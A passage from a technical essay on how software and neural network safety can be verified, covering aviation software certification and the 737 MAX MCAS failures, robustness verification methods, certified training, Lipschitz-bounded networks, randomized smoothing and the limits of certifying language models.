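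The argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could complete the required number of tests in 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight-control systems, which handle ten or more inputs per second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

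Regulators therefore rely partly on the design of the whole aircraft, rather than asking for a measured failure rate for software. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a guide to safety analysis, tells designers to assume that single failures will happen and to make sure that the aircraft can still fly and land safely. Duplicate parts help with hardware failures because two parts seldom wear out in the same hour, but a programming error will affect two computers running the same program at the same moment. For software, regulators rely on the development process and require more of it at higher levels. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to any level, so an engineer cannot enter "level A" into a safety calculation as $10^{-9}$.

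A proof doesn't supply the missing number either. The target applies to failure conditions of the aircraft's systems, which can also result from a broken sensor, a hardware fault or a wrong requirement. Even a perfect proof that the code meets its requirements would not remove these other causes.

### Correct code for the wrong job

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) studied software errors found during late testing of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Most often, these errors arose because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because people had misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Coding mistakes inside a single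 module were rare, partly because earlier tests had already removed many of them, so the study doesn't show that programmers seldom make such mistakes. A proof of each function against its written requirements would have missed most of the dangerous errors that remained after ordinary checking.

The Boeing 737 MAX had an error of this kind in service. Its engines were larger and sat farther forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing compensated with a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle reading from a sensor was high. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing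 346 people.

In 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators published their final report on the Lion Air crash. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and the one it was using read about 21 degrees too high. Each time the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again. In its safety analysis, Boeing had rated an unintended activation as major rather than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. A major rating did not require the detailed failure analysis that a catastrophic rating would have, and the investigators found that the single-sensor design had met the certification requirements.

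Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, also concluded that the most probable cause of the second crash was repeated MCAS commands triggered by a false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS had played a part but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's response.

With the flaps up and the autopilot off, what MCAS had to do was roughly this:

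$$\text{if the reported angle exceeds the limit, push the nose down.}$$

On both flights, the code pushed the nose down when the measured angle was too high, so a proof of this behavior would have been valid. But people needed a system that pushed the nose down when the *actual* angle was too high. The two are equivalent only if the sensor is right, and on both flights it was wrong.

Another part of the software did not meet its requirements. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn its pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The Indonesian investigators listed this among the contributing factors. Trying to prove that the software met the written requirement could have caught the error.

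### The safety record

Defenders of the present system can point to its results. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no deaths had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since the standard's previous version appeared in 1992. That claim doesn't cover deaths caused by faulty requirements, but flying overall has also become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died per 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one per 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. The recent figure includes both 737 MAX crashes.

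Better engines, pilot training and air traffic control contributed to this improvement, so it is impossible to say how much of it is due to the software standard. The record does support the broader claim that aviation as a whole can become very safe without proof that its software is safe. Crews report incidents, investigators publish what they find, and authorities can order changes to every aircraft of a type.

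But this way of learning works only if people notice a problem and act in time. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, but they left important symptoms out of the maintenance log. After the crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, regulators grounded the fleet. By the time the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed the requirements for MCAS. The system now compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree, and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high.

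## How can behavior be proved for every input near a given one?

Programmers could supply the intermediate statements for a proof about flight software, such as a function's contract, but a verifier has to compute them for a trained neural network. For each unit in the network, it computes a range that the unit's value cannot leave while the input stays within a given region, much as Astrée does for the variables of a flight-control program. Researchers have mostly used this technique to prove local robustness, which means that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a given distance of a chosen input.

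### Why researchers settled on this property

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces interest in local robustness to two groups that independently found the same weakness in the early 2010s. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade a trained classifier by treating the attack as a minimization problem. Szegedy and colleagues found that deep image classifiers mislabel some pictures that look identical to ones they label correctly, and called such pictures adversarial examples.

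Anyone who has the network's weights can find small changes that make it mislabel a picture by calculating how each pixel affects the score of the right label, shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers that score, and repeating. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the answer, so tests with noisy pictures would miss the problem.

Many of the defenses that followed failed once someone tuned an attack better. The best-known defense, adversarial training, teaches the network using the most harmful pictures that an attack can find. It helps a lot but cannot give a guarantee, because a failed attack, like a passed test, does not rule out harmful pictures.

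Local robustness is also easy to specify, because it doesn't require a definition of a cat. A person labels one photograph, and the only other assumption is that a barely visible change to the photograph doesn't change the correct label.

The usual way to measure a change is by the largest difference in any single input value:

$$\|x - c\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i - c_i|.$$

With this maximum-change distance, a network is locally robust at an input $c$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

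$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - c\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{label}(x) = \text{label}(c).$$

The inputs that satisfy the condition form a box around $c$. Digital photographs usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8.

We can reduce the question to a single number. If $y$ is the label of $c$ and $f_j(x)$ is the score of label $j$, the margin is

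$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x).$$

The label stays the same as long as the margin is positive, so the network is robust if the smallest margin in the box is above zero. An attack tries particular inputs, and each margin it finds is an upper bound on the smallest one. A verifier calculates a lower bound. A positive lower bound proves that the network is robust, and a negative margin found by an attack proves that it isn't. Otherwise the question is still open.

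### Three methods on one small network

Take a network with two inputs whose margin is

$$m = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + 0.1.$$

At the chosen input (1, 0.5), the margin is 1.1. With a radius of 0.5, $x_1$ can range from 0.5 to 1.5 and $x_2$ from 0 to 1. Does the margin stay positive for all of these inputs?

The quickest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each unit can have. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and the ReLU leaves this range as it is. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and the ReLU cuts this to between 0 and 1.5. The worst combination gives

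$$m \ge 0.5 - 1.5 + 0.1 = -0.9,$$

which proves nothing. The two halves of this calculation contradict each other: the sum is 0.5 only if $x_1$ is 0.5, and the difference is 1.5 only if $x_1$ is 1.5. Interval bounds lose track of the fact that both units depend on the same input.

A larger network needs the same arithmetic in bulk. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes each layer's box by its midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, and a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns them into

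$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the table of weights with every minus sign removed. Repeating this layer by layer is the simplest form of bound propagation, and it takes little more work than running the network. The errors build up, however. As *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

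A linear relaxation keeps the connection to the inputs. The sum is positive everywhere in the box, so its ReLU does nothing and we can write $x_1 + x_2$ in its place. The difference can have either sign, which makes its unit "unstable". Between −0.5 and 1.5, the bent graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line through its two endpoints, so

$$\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) \le 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2) + 0.375.$$

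Substituting both expressions gives a bound in terms of the inputs themselves:

$$m \ge 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 0.275 \ge -0.15.$$

This is much better but still negative. The straight line allows extra values but leaves out none that can occur, so the method is sound for the same reason as Astrée.

The third method splits the problem into two cases. If $x_1 - x_2$ is zero or more, its ReLU leaves it unchanged, and $m = 2x_2 + 0.1$, which is at least 0.1. If $x_1 - x_2$ is negative, its ReLU outputs zero, and $m = x_1 + x_2 + 0.1$, which is at least 0.6. Every input falls into one of these cases, so $m \ge 0.1$ throughout the box and the property holds. Airbus's engineers removed false alarms in a similar way by setting Astrée to consider each table position separately.

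At a radius of 0.6, no sound method can succeed, because the box now contains the input (1, −0.1), where the margin is −0.1. Repeating the three calculations for other radii shows how far each method gets:

| Method | Lower limit on $m$ at radius 0.5 | Proves the property for radii below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.9 | 0.275 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| Splitting | 0.1 | 0.55 |

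The last figure is the true limit for this network, because the margin reaches zero at (1, −0.05). Between 0.275 and 0.55, the network is robust, but at least one of the methods that need less computation may fail to prove it.

### Branch and bound, and why it can take so long

Verifiers for real networks combine these methods in branch and bound. The verifier first uses a fast method to calculate a lower limit for the whole box. If the limit is negative, it picks an unstable unit, splits the problem into two cases, where the unit's input is positive and where it is negative, and calculates a new limit for each. It drops every case whose limit is positive and splits the others again. Eventually it either runs out of cases, which proves the property, or finds an input with a negative margin.

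This makes the method complete, but a network with $n$ unstable units can require up to $2^n$ cases, which is more than a billion billion when $n = 60$.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property of this kind, so the difficulty is not limited to one procedure. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only a single run of the network. But a method that always found a counterexample or ruled one out, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, could also be used to solve many notoriously hard problems in logic, scheduling and other fields. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

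Verifying a network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that encode such puzzles. Each puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and solving it means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For this clause, the unit $\max(0,\, b - a - c)$ outputs 1 if A and C are false and B is true, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. Two more units per variable can detect values strictly between 0 and 1. An input that keeps all of these units at zero solves the puzzle, so a complete verifier for ReLU networks can also solve every puzzle of this type.

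The theorem concerns the worst case, though. In a small box around a photograph, many units keep the same sign throughout, so they never need splitting, and good lower bounds rule out most of the remaining cases early.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, gets much of its speed from computing better limits. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above the bent graph of an unstable unit, so the tool adjusts thousands of these slopes together to raise the final limit as far as possible. It also uses the conditions that define each case. In the example above, the negative case has $x_1 < x_2$. Using this condition raises the limit from 0.6 to 1.1, because $x_1$ is at least 0.5 and so $x_2$ must be too. The tool runs these calculations for many cases at once on graphics processors.

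### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 3,618 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025 according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had developed it in two months by having an AI system, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write the code. (Some tools returned wrong answers, which is a matter for a later section.)

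A score of 94 percent depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Some people who proposed tasks had removed the ones that simple methods could settle, while others had shrunk their networks so that verifiers could handle them.

The smallest networks had a few hundred weights, and a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks had about 13,000 weights and five inputs. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, had 138 million weights and about 150,000 inputs, but it was used in only 18 tasks, and in some of those only one pixel could change. Several other large networks had very few inputs, including a group with up to 68 million weights and only five inputs that generates pictures of a road and estimates the distance to the car ahead. The number of inputs that can vary, the size of the box and the way the network was trained matter as much as the number of weights.

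The competition also included two vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic design as today's language models. One had two layers and the other had three, with about 70,000 weights each, whereas the original base vision transformer had twelve layers and 86 million weights. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these tasks, deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow and replaced one of the standard components. Even so, the tasks allowed a change of only 1/255, and the networks classified about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

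### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Ordinary training produces networks that are hard to certify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) notes that adversarially trained networks resist attacks well but cannot be certified by verifiers in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore build the verifier's calculation into training.

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are. Ideally, the loss for each picture would be the worst one anywhere in the box around it, but calculating this is as hard as verification. An attack gives a value that may be too low, and bound propagation gives one that may be too high:

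$$L_{\text{attack}} \le L_{\text{worst}} \le L_{\text{bound}}.$$

Certified training reduces the value on the right. If it becomes small enough, the network is provably robust at that picture. Newer methods mix the two values. One of the most successful, MTL-IBP, uses

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{bound}} + (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}},$$

and the developer chooses $\alpha$ to put more or less weight on provability.

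Interval bounds are the loosest, yet they work best for training. De Palma attributes this to how smoothly they change with the weights, which makes it easier for training to find improvements. A verifier then uses tighter relaxations to check the finished network.

All of this lowers accuracy. Under interval bounds, every layer multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of its weights, so training has to keep the weights small or keep units away from the bend in the ReLU. Either constraint limits how well the network can fit the pictures.

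The competition report gives figures for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN also proved local robustness. Each network was tested on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image for α,β-CROWN.

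| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

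Networks trained without regard for robustness classify well over 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training at a perturbation radius of 8/255 lowers this to 57 percent, and for only about three in five of those correctly classified images can the verifier prove that the classification holds for every input within that radius.

Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, so nobody knows whether the network is robust on those images. Faster verifiers would help most at the smaller radius. If every undecided image turned out to be robust, the first network's certified accuracy would rise from 66.04 to 72.62 percent. At 8/255, the same assumption raises it only from 35.49 to 36.83 percent. So for about a fifth of the test images, that network labels the original correctly but mislabels some nearby image, and better verification cannot change that.

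Certified accuracy at the larger radius, 8/255, has hardly changed in years. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, list 35.3 percent for plain interval-bound training, one of the oldest methods, with a standard accuracy of 48.9 percent. Later methods have improved almost only the standard accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared four training methods, all tuned with equal care, and also found only marginal progress at this radius. Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods had come from poor tuning of the old ones.

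Kaulen and colleagues also report that researchers commonly choose their training settings by looking at results on the same test images they later use to report accuracy, which favors settings that happen to suit those images. When the team chose settings using separate images instead, every method did worse on the test set. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably somewhat too high as estimates for new photographs, even if every individual proof is correct.

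Adversarially trained networks do far better against actual attacks. Brau and colleagues cite one, trained on 300 million generated images, that withstood the attacks on 74 percent of CIFAR-10 test images. A stronger attack might succeed on some of those images, but some of the gap between 74 and 35 percent may well be robustness that nobody can yet prove. De Palma used part of it by training certifiable networks to imitate the internal features of adversarially trained ones, which improved the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy.

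### Networks with a built-in limit

Another approach avoids the search by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by any distance changes the output by at most $L$ times that distance. If the margin is large and $L$ is small, the label cannot change nearby.

In the small network from before, if each input changes by at most $\delta$, the sum and the difference each change by at most $2\delta$, and subtracting one from the other could double this again. Multiplying the layers' constants therefore gives $L = 4$, and the margin of 1.1 guarantees a radius of 1.1/4 = 0.275, no better than interval bounds. But the true constant of the whole network is 2, which gives the exact radius, 0.55. For a deep network, the product of the layers' constants is usually far too large to be useful, and the true constant is hard to calculate.

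Lipschitz-bounded networks get around this by using only layers with a constant of 1, so the product is also 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. These networks normally measure distance in the Euclidean way, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brau and colleagues state the resulting guarantee: the label stays the same for every change shorter than

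$$\frac{m(c)}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

The formula includes $\sqrt{2}$ because one score can fall while another rises. Every value in the formula is available after running the network once, so computing a certificate takes a fraction of a second, whereas branch and bound may take a quarter of an hour.

A large margin does not guarantee that nearby inputs get the same classification unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues measured how the margin changes around one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary network, it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, whereas in a Lipschitz-bounded network the classification was guaranteed to stay the same within a distance of about 0.24.

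These networks have grown quickly. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with up to two billion weights, far larger than anything in the verification competition. On CIFAR-10, a version with 512 million weights, trained with additional generated images, reached a standard accuracy of 92.7 percent and a certified accuracy of 81.7 percent at a Euclidean distance of 36/255. Its certified accuracy falls to 68.6 percent at 72/255 and 55.8 percent at 108/255. On ImageNet, a much harder collection with 1,000 categories, the largest version reached 57.0 percent standard and 41.2 percent certified accuracy at 36/255. A separate version, trained for a distance of 1, reached 41.0 percent standard and 22.4 percent certified accuracy at that distance.

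It would be easy to read 81.7 percent as more than twice as good as 35.49 percent, but the two figures concern different sets of changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 color values. Changing every one of them by 8/255 produces a Euclidean distance of

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx \frac{443}{255},$$

which is twelve times the distance at which Hu and colleagues certified 81.7 percent. On the other hand, changing a single color value by 30 steps stays within their limit but breaks the limit of eight steps per value. Neither guarantee includes the other.

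Lai and colleagues certified one of their Lipschitz-bounded networks on 70.6 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean distance of 36/255. When they attacked the same network with changes of up to 8/255 in every value, it classified only 21.0 percent correctly, a smaller share than interval-trained networks can certify at that radius.

The approach also doesn't carry over easily to transformers. Their central operation, attention, multiplies the input by itself, so the rate at which its output changes can increase without limit as the input gets larger. Researchers have built modified versions of attention that do limit this rate, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for older designs. Randomized smoothing, a statistical technique covered in the next section, works with any classifier.

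### What a certified accuracy promises

The 35.49 percent figure means that, for 3,549 of 10,000 specific photographs, one particular network provably gives the right label as long as no color value changes by more than eight steps. Each of those 3,549 results is a separate theorem about one photograph.

If new photographs come from the same source as the test images, we can expect a similar share to be certifiable. This is an ordinary statistical inference that can be wrong, and the count doesn't guarantee anything about the next photograph. A user can run the verifier on a new photograph to find out whether the network's answer is stable for similar inputs, but not whether the answer is right.

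The figure also doesn't cover other changes that people would consider just as harmless. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but changes some values by up to 255 steps where black borders white. Turning the picture slightly, dimming the light or adding a little fog can also change many values by more than the limit of eight steps. The certificate provides no evidence about whether a network handles these changes well.

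Researchers can write separate specifications for some of these changes, and the 2026 competition included a few. One set of tasks covered camera movements in a room, which had to be tiny, such as 0.01 millimeters forward or 0.00025 degrees to the side. Another set covered images of handwritten digits that lean to one side. No simple formula describes every natural way a digit can lean, so the task designers trained a second network to produce leaning digits and placed it in front of the classifier. A proof then covers the pictures that the second network produces within a given range of settings. It does not establish whether the specification includes the leaning digits that people actually write.

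Since local certificates do not combine into a global one, some researchers have tried to prove a global property directly. A useful classifier has to change its label somewhere, so *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) allows the label to change wherever the network's confidence is low. Its property requires any two nearby inputs to get the same label if the network is highly confident about both.

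Proving this global property is much harder than proving local robustness, because the verifier has to consider every pair of nearby inputs instead of only the inputs near one point. Earlier tools could manage networks with about 15 ReLU units. Athavale and colleagues verified networks with up to 500 by bounding the difference between two runs directly, instead of bounding each run separately and subtracting. Tools for local robustness can handle thousands of units. Even the global property concerns only consistency, so a network that gave every input the same label with complete confidence would satisfy it.

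## What can be certified about networks too large for exact proof, including language models?

Bound propagation follows a region of inputs through every layer, so its success depends on the network's size and design. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's answers. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies the majority answer with a statistical bound. Lecuyer and colleagues used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then replaced their loose guarantee with a tight one.

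### How a vote becomes a guarantee

Let $f$ be any classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often when every value in the input $x$ receives its own random noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; \Pr[f(x + \eta) = y], \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose $f$ gives the label "dog" to at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies of a photograph, and $p$ is more than one half. Then $g$ gives the label "dog" to every picture within a Euclidean distance of

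$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area under the curve to its left. It is 0 when $p = 0.5$ and 2.33 when $p = 0.99$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 1.16.

To see why this holds, suppose an attacker shifts the photograph by $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount and still overlaps the old cloud, so the share of "dog" votes can't collapse at once. We don't know which noisy copies $f$ labels as something else, so we assume the arrangement that would help the attacker most. That arrangement puts all the other labels where the shift increases the number of copies most, which is far out in the direction of $\delta$. The worst possible $f$ therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, at a distance of $2.33\sigma$ from the photograph if $p = 0.99$. For this classifier,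 the share of "dog" votes after the shift is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which falls to one half when the length of the shift reaches $R$. Every other classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least as many "dog" votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary really does change its answer just beyond $R$.

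Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the certifying program estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. It then draws 100,000 new copies, counts how many receive that label, and calculates a lower limit for $p$ that has at most a 0.001 probability of being wrong. If the limit is above one half, the program reports the label and the radius; otherwise, it abstains.

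Counting votes from a finite number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the vote establishes only that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, so $R$ cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit to only about $4.3\sigma$. Certifying a large distance therefore requires a lot of noise, but too much noise hides what the picture shows.

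### The best certified accuracies

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures because they weren't trained on any, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. Later systems clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise, and then classify the result. The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ can be the diffusion model and classifier combined.

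Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model sometimes misjudges the noise and produces a picture too far from the original. They searched for the noise that caused the most harmful misjudgments and trained the classifier on the results. Their ImageNet system combines a diffusion model of 552 million weights with a classifier of 87 million. Its certified accuracies are among the highest that anyone has published for smoothing on ImageNet:

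| Euclidean distance | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The newer figures come from only 100 photographs, so the 74 percent has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The best earlier system in the same comparison certified 68 percent, or six fewer photographs. Smoothing's lead over deterministic methods is much larger. At a distance of 1, smoothing certifies 64 percent, while the Lipschitz-bounded network of Hu and colleagues certifies only 22.4 percent. That network's guarantee, though, cannot be wrong because of a misleading sample.

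*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0 percent on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 3, where the best earlier method reached 29.2 percent. Distance here is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, which is never smaller than the Euclidean distance. The method also replaces most of the vote counting with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. This approximation can err in either direction, unlike the straight lines in bound propagation, which are placed so that they can err in only one. I would therefore not compare the method's figures with ones that come from counted votes.

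Counting is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for a standard set of 50,000 at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Certification takes even longer if a diffusion model first cleans every copy.

*RRISE* avoids most of this work by training a second network to predict the vote shares. It then checks the predictions on a separate set of pictures to learn how much to shrink the radii. A radius can now be false either because of bad luck in drawing noise for a picture or because the second network is wrong about that picture, and the check limits only how often this happens among pictures from the same source. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also offers certificates that need less computation, with "marginal guarantees", which hold on average over inputs.

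### What the radius covers

The certificate applies to the vote $g$. The network $f$ is as easy to fool as before, so the protection requires running the vote every time the system is used. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, a vote with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture, but the system abstained on 12 percent of pictures because the result was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent. An attacker who changes the picture within the certified radius cannot make another label win, but can bring the vote close enough to a tie that the system abstains.

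The risk of error also grows with the number of certificates. If each certificate has a 0.1 percent chance of resting on a misleading sample, we should expect up to 50 such cases among 50,000 certificates. Some of those radii may still be correct, but nobody can tell which.

The Euclidean distance hides a weakness in inputs with many values. Changing each of $d$ values by $t$ produces a Euclidean distance of $t\sqrt{d}$. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a radius of 1.16 allows a change in every value of only

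$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.003 \approx \frac{0.76}{255},$$

which is less than one step of brightness. To cover changes of 8/255 in every value, the radius would have to be about 12.2. Since $R$ cannot exceed $3.8\sigma$, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 3.2, on values that run from 0 to 1. Very little of the photograph would survive. A better proof can't help here, because the vote shares under Gaussian noise support a Euclidean radius and nothing beyond it.

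Cohen and colleagues reply that sharper pictures tolerate more noise. If a picture has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels divides the noise by four and leaves the content recognizable. We can therefore use four times the noise and certify four times the radius. But $\sqrt{d}$ is also four times as large, so when every pixel changes slightly, the certified change per value stays the same. The argument also depends on neighboring pixels being alike, which need not hold for other data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that looks for attacks in network traffic. It tests the model against attacks that limit the change to each value, and warns that its Euclidean certificate does not cover all of them.

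Mistakes in the mathematics are another risk. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits a method named AuditVotes, which discards some of the noisy copies before the vote. The published theorem calculates the radius from a label's share of the remaining votes, but its proof deals with shares of all the copies. Suppose the filter discards half the copies, and the classifier labels 45 percent of all copies "dog" and 5 percent "cat". Dog then has 90 percent of the remaining votes, for a radius of $1.28\sigma$. However, a change to the picture also changes which copies the filter discards. The general theorem by Cohen and colleagues, which uses the runner-up's share as well, supports only

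$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.45) - \Phi^{-1}(0.05)\right) \approx 0.76\,\sigma.$$

### Why text is harder than pictures

Almost every photograph can be changed slightly and still look identical, but a sentence can't. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with no intermediate values between them. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve the meaning. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

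A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and we can measure distances between embeddings. But a small region around the embedding of "doctor" may contain no other word, so a proof that the model is stable throughout this region would cover no other input that a user could type. A region large enough to include "physician" may also include words with other meanings and countless points that match no word.

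Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build regions out of synonyms instead. For each word, they take the smallest convex shape that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms, and they combine these shapes for the whole sentence. A sentence with 20 words and five alternatives for each has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, versions, and one region contains them all. They also found that replacing one word with a synonym from a standard dictionary changed the next-token prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in 21 percent of cases.

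A changed output is not always a fault in a language model. People agree that a tiny change to a photograph of a dog should not change its label. But when a model continues a text, a different next word may be just as good, and dictionary synonyms do not always fit the sentence. Verification methods are designed to prove that an answer stays the same. That is often unnecessary for a language model, and it is not sufficient either, because an unchanged answer can still be false or harmful.

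### Following a region through a transformer

To process a token, attention in a transformer language model scores each token it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average information from those tokens. Computing each score requires multiplying quantities that both depend on the input, which complicates bound propagation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier that could handle this and used it on models that classify text as positive or negative.

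A small calculation shows how quickly precision disappears. Take two tokens whose scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The weight of the first token is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}},$$

which always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Interval bounds treat the top and the bottom of the fraction separately and give a range from 0.18 to 1.36, although a weight can never exceed 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) calculates the exact range of the weighted average for any given box of scores, which is possible because the extremes always occur at corners of the box. It cannot repair a box that earlier layers have already made too wide.

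Many verifiers for text use zonotopes, which *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), a proposal for proving that language models are fair, defines as sets of the form

$$\{\,c + \beta_1 g_1 + \dots + \beta_q g_q \;:\; -1 \le \beta_j \le 1\,\}.$$

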